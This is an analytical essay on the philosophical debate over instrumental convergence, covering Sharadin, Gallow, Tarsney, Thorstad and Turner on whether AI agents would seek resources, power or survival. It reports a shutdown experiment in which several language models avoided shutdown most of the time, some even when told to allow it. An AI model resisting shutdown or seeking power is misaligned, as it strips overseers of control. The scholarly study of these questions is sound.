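Sharadin sees no reason to believe that seeking extreme resources promotes almost any goal. He imagines ordering possible worlds by how many resources an agent has, and he grants that an agent that seeks extreme resources will get them. But if the agent's goal is to count grains of sand, being richer in one world than in another doesn't by itself mean it has counted more grains there. Similarly, if Sharadin has a million dollars and wants a stick of gum, gaining one more dollar doesn't bring the world any closer to what he wants.

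Someone might reply that no two worlds are exactly alike, so one of them must always fit a goal slightly better. Sharadin answers that two worlds can differ without either being the closer match. His example compares a world where you are Treasury Secretary and married to the President with one where you are Treasury Secretary and engaged to the President. He thinks there is no good answer to which is more like the actual world.

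Extreme resources would suit some goals better, such as owning a galaxy. But an agent with that goal would be dangerous because of what it wanted, whereas Bostrom's argument was supposed to show that agents would be dangerous even if their goals had nothing to do with resources.

A defender of instrumental convergence could reply that resources are useful because of what an agent can do with them later. A sand counter with a fortune could buy better equipment or keep itself running long enough to finish. Sharadin accepts that this could make a complete count more likely, but the reply relies on the probabilistic account again. The defender will need a baseline, and the problems with baselines will lead them to the contrastive account. They will then face the choice between extreme resources and moderate ones.

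This answer is fair, but it also shows that the fit-based account can do little by itself. If we look only at how well the world matches a goal immediately after an action, hardly any preparation promotes a goal. Someone who wants to count the sand on Boracay hasn't counted any by buying a ticket there. Sharadin and Dellsén's lottery is a stronger example, because someone who wants $100 and spends $1 on a ticket has moved further from $100, although their chance of getting it has gone up. If an account implies that buying the ticket doesn't promote their desire, it will naturally imply that resources don't promote most goals, but it would also imply that most ordinary means don't promote their ends.

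A defender of Bostrom could try to avoid probability by pointing out that a possible world includes its future. The world where an agent acquires a fortune therefore includes whatever the agent does with it. If the agent would use the money to count every grain, that world fits its goal better than one where it stays poor and gives up halfway. Sharadin doesn't discuss this reading, which conflicts with his claim that resources improve the fit only when the goal itself involves them. But the reading doesn't rescue Bostrom's premise, because the gum buyer's future contains one stick of gum whether he has a million dollars or a million and one, and acquiring a galaxy brings an agent no closer to joining the middle class.

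Sharadin says that his criticisms of the contrastive version of Bostrom's argument apply equally to a version that uses the combined account, which compares the expected fit of two actions. They do apply to easy and humble goals, but goals that allow partial success are more favourable to Bostrom. Suppose an agent whose goal is to count grains of sand can never finish, but would count 99% of them with moderate resources and 99.9% with extreme ones. The probability of a complete count is zero in both cases, so on the purely probabilistic version, seeking extreme resources does not promote the goal. But if we measure fit by the share of grains counted, the expected fit rises from .99 to .999. On the combined account, which Sharadin and Dellsén proposed, the agent therefore has a reason to seek extreme resources rather than moderate ones.

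## Open-ended goals, expected utility and the strength of reasons

Many of Bostrom's examples are what Sharadin calls open-ended goals, rather than easy or humble ones. An agent that calculates decimals of pi will never finish, so it seems that it could always use more computers. It could build ever larger data centres to store its digits, for example, or research superconductors to make its computers more efficient. The strongest objection Sharadin considers is that his argument overlooks such goals.

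Sharadin replies that Bostrom's conclusion is about superintelligent agents in general. Even if seeking extreme resources promotes open-ended goals, Bostrom would still have to show that most possible goals are open-ended, or at least that superintelligent agents are likely to have such goals. Sharadin also doubts that seeking extreme resources generally promotes even open-ended goals, because having resources is different from pursuing them. For example, he would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them.

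### Having resources and pursuing them

Extreme resources are harder to get than moderate ones, and a failed attempt to get them can do much more damage. Gallow makes a similar point in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail. He thinks Bostrom moves too quickly from the claim that resources would be valuable to an agent to the claim that the agent will pursue them.

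Some invented figures show when the difference matters. Suppose an agent has a .6 chance of achieving its goal if it seeks moderate resources. If it seeks extreme resources, it has a .9 chance if it wins them and a .1 chance if it doesn't. Let *q* be the probability that it wins them. Then:

*pr(success | seek extreme) = .9q + .1(1 − q) = .1 + .8q*

This exceeds .6 only if *q* exceeds .625. An agent with an even chance of winning the resources should settle for moderate ones, since seeking extreme resources would give it only a .5 chance of success. An agent with a .95 chance of winning them should seek them, because its chance of success would be .86.

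The reply about pursuit therefore becomes weaker as the agent becomes more capable, and Bostrom is writing about superintelligent agents. Some people say that acquiring resources would have only small downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that they are assuming something about its desires, because a downside is something an agent doesn't want. This is a good answer if the downside is time or effort. But the probability of winning depends on the agent's abilities and its rivals, whatever it wants.

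The figures also assume that the agent either achieves its goal or doesn't, which doesn't suit open-ended goals. For an agent that calculates pi, the expected number of digits matters. Suppose moderate resources would certainly produce a trillion digits, extreme resources would produce a million times as many, and a failed attempt to get extreme resources would produce none. An agent that valued every digit equally should try for extreme resources if its chance of getting them was better than one in a million. It would need better odds if it cared less about each further digit. So the risk of failure is a weaker deterrent for some open-ended goals than for goals with a definite point of success.

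### How many goals are open-ended

Sharadin also discusses the suggestion that a large proportion of the goals we can expect a superintelligence to have would require extreme resources. He says nobody has given a reason to believe this, and that sampling goals at random doesn't support it. He adds that Bostrom can't appeal to proportions anyway, because his argument is meant to be agnostic about what an agent wants. This last point seems mistaken. Someone who draws a card from a shuffled pack without looking doesn't know which card it is, but can still say it probably isn't an ace. Bostrom could likewise know nothing about a particular agent's goal and still make a claim about most possible goals.

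Sharadin relies on Gallow for the claim about random sampling. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns each possible world a random number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. He assumes that every world's number has the same expected value, is distributed symmetrically around that value, and is independent of the other worlds' numbers. Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

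Gallow proves that, for any two acts, Sia's random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. So if she could only seek extreme resources or not seek them, she would be equally likely to do either. With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to have the highest expected utility. If the random utilities follow a bell curve, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act's expected utility is an average over the worlds it might lead to, and averaging random numbers tends to cancel out the extremes. The expected utility of an act with four equally likely results varies half as much as that of an act with one certain result. The certain act is therefore more likely to come out best, and also more likely to come out worst. The effect can be modest, as in one of Gallow's examples, where Sia's chances of choosing each of three acts are about 38%, 33%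 and 29%.

Two other biases appear when Sia makes a series of choices. One is towards acts that give her more choices later. Suppose someone offers her five prizes, one each day, and she has to take exactly one. She will wait on the first day unless the first prize is her favourite, so if each is equally likely to be her favourite, the probability that she waits is four-fifths.

Sia's other bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them and end up with *a*. If the three possible results are equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep her desires two times out of three. This partly supports Bostrom, though Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

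Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources. He argues that a bias towards having more choices doesn't imply a bias towards survival. In his counterexample, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. Playing can lead to more choices, so random desires make her more likely to play. He also warns that one choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

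Sharadin cites Gallow as positive reason to think that open-ended goals don't make up most possible goals. But Gallow's method largely guarantees this result, because how much Sia, his hypothetical agent, values a world with a trillion digits of pi is independent of how much she values one with a trillion and one. Hardly any agents with such desires would want either as many digits as possible or only a stick of gum. Gallow's results are a serious problem for anyone who hopes to predict resource-seeking without knowing anything about an agent's goals, but they are much weaker evidence about whether open-ended goals outnumber easy ones.

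### Random goals and trained systems

Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. Gallow agrees it is fair to suspect that a system trained for some task is more likely to want to do that task than to have any of the countless other possible goals. He sets this worry aside to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad raises a similar worry about a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Turner and colleagues model an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each one. They consider the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states. They show that, under certain conditions, at least as many of these reassignments favour an act that leaves more options open as favour one that leaves fewer. Shutdown leaves the agent in a single state forever, so most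 reassignments tend to favour avoiding it.

Thorstad replies that we can learn little from this about what a particular agent will want. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would turn him into a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of swaps that favour crime, but it would hardly make him more likely to commit a crime. He thinks the same is true of an AI that can learn values and receives reasonably good training.

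He also shows that the number of states depends on how we draw the model. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that agents will tend to go there. We could then make them safe just by telling them about it. If we think a clever agent would treat Dreamland much like being switched off, we shouldn't draw conclusions from the number of states.

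Thorstad's objection also makes Sharadin's question about proportions less important. If training shapes what an AI wants, it matters little what share of possible goals are open-ended. A company might train an AI to make as much money as possible, and the rarity of that goal among possible goals would not make the AI any safer. Sharadin can accept this, since he agrees that agents with certain goals could be very dangerous. But the danger would then depend on what developers do, which we can't learn from the orthogonality thesis or random sampling.

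*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of the language model OLMo-3 at different stages of its training, similarly argues that critiques such as Gallow's don't remove the safety concern but do change what evidence is needed. It also warns that a model can behave as the convergence thesis predicts without having a corresponding internal goal.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad discusses a shutdown experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and kept working between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for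 Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply. The experiment concerns survival rather than resources, but it suggests that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on its instructions and on how its developer trained it.

### The reply from expected utility

A defender of Bostrom could avoid the debate about promotion by returning to Omohundro's agents, which choose the option with the highest expected utility. This is a good reply to Sharadin's demand for an account of promotion. It also suits open-ended goals, since an agent's utility can rise with every digit it calculates.

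But it doesn't show that extreme resources are better than moderate ones. The expected fit that Sharadin and Dellsén use is also a weighted sum over possible outcomes. If an agent has a single goal and its utility measures how well the world fits that goal, the act with the higher expected fit always has the higher expected utility too, so Sharadin's easy and humble goals are still counterexamples.

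In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney works out how much this approach can show. He thinks of power as the ability to bring about a wide range of "lotteries", meaning probability distributions over final outcomes. Like Gallow, he considers agents with random utility functions, but he assumes less about them. He favours no outcome in advance and excludes only agents that are indifferent between all outcomes.

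Suppose an agent can choose between two positions, one of which offers every lottery the other does and some extra ones. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the position with the extra lotteries, because they can't make the agent worse off and some agents will like one of them best. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, because it can improve slightly on its best lottery in the smaller set by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. It will even accept a small enough risk of something bad to reach the better position. This gives the agent a reason to pursue power as well as to have it, though Tarsney doesn't calculate how much risk agents would accept.

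Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may give an agent this kind of power, but he admits that supposing they help with every goal is quite an idealisation. If a fortune leaves the chance of success of Sharadin's gum buyer at .99, for example, it doesn't extend his options in every direction.

Tarsney is also more favourable than Gallow to the idea that agents will want to survive. A surviving agent could do nothing, and Tarsney supposes that this would lead to roughly the same lottery as being dead, so survival only adds options. In Gallow's model, a world where Sia survives and does nothing differs from one where she is dead, and she might prefer either. Gallow thinks treating these worlds as different is more realistic because agents may care about what they do as well as what results. For instance, an agent that loves calculating pi might not want to stop calculating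 to attack humanity. Tarsney's model seems better suited to an agent that cares only about results, such as how many paperclips there are.

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one random agents are more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one of them, which leaves the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, which leaves each of the others at 1/12. An agent that likes every outcome except one will choose the first position, where it can rule that one out. An agent that likes only one outcome will choose the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/4 rather than 1/9. We can't tell which choice is more likely without knowing something about what agents want.

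The prediction is more useful if an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position has higher expected utility for any agent, and Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. He makes an exception for agents that already have very good prospects without it, which would include many agents with easy goals. He also expects the thesis to predict much less in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power and seeking more power is often risky.

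Having power in Tarsney's sense doesn't always reduce anyone else's power. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But if agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power will at least partly limit another's.

Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. So even if Sharadin refutes the claim that almost all goals give an agent a reason to seek extreme resources, the danger could still be serious if only half of all goals do.

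### How strong the reason would be

Sharadin says in a footnote that even if agents have reasons to seek extreme resources, these reasons are probably very weak. He cites a companion paper, "How Strong Are The Instrumental Reasons to Destroy Humanity?", in which he argues that they may be as weak as reasons can be. He dates it 2024 but names no journal, and it doesn't seem to be publicly available.

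A weak reason to seek extreme resources is reassuring only if something outweighs it. On the contrastive account, a goal that gives an agent a reason to seek extreme resources rather than moderate ones can't also give it a reason to do the opposite. A reason for restraint would have to come from another goal.

Suppose an agent values finishing a project at 100 units, and acquiring extreme resources would raise its chance of finishing by one in 10,000. The expected gain is 0.01 units. If the agent also cared about people, and counted the resulting harm to them as a loss of one unit, the loss would be 100 times the gain.

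Thorstad relies on this kind of conflict between goals. He distinguishes three claims that defenders of instrumental convergence often run together:

- *Goal Realization:* certain things would make a wide range of goals more likely to be achieved.
- *Goal Pursuit:* a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:* they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power in an existential catastrophe.

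Thorstad argues that the case for existential danger needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and that showing that power is useful doesn't establish it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some money, but very few want to rule the world. Thorstad's objection would still apply if Sharadin were wrong about promotion.

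Thorstad's argument assumes that AI systems will have other goals that restrain them, as people do. He accepts that training may give them somewhat wrong goals, but he argues that small errors wouldn't make them a threat to humanity. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea, for example, would be misaligned but not a threat. To be a threat, it would have to care far too little about people losing power, or care so much about something else that this outweighed the harm.

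Thorstad offers an exchange with OpenAI's GPT-4o as evidence that language models understand such limits. He asked it to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused. This shows that the model could recognise an unacceptable plan when someone described one, but it is much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do while acting on its own.

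### Reception

Philosophers have cited Sharadin's paper more often than they have discussed it. Tarsney mentions it in a footnote as a sceptical view of instrumental convergence, and he thanks Sharadin for comments on his own paper. Thorstad's paper on shutdown lists it in a footnote among works that challenge the convergence argument, but his paper on power-seeking doesn't cite it. Willem Fourie's *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (2025) includes it in lists of references on the subject. None of them examines Sharadin's argument about promotion. No direct reply to it seems to have attracted attention by December 2026, though one may exist.
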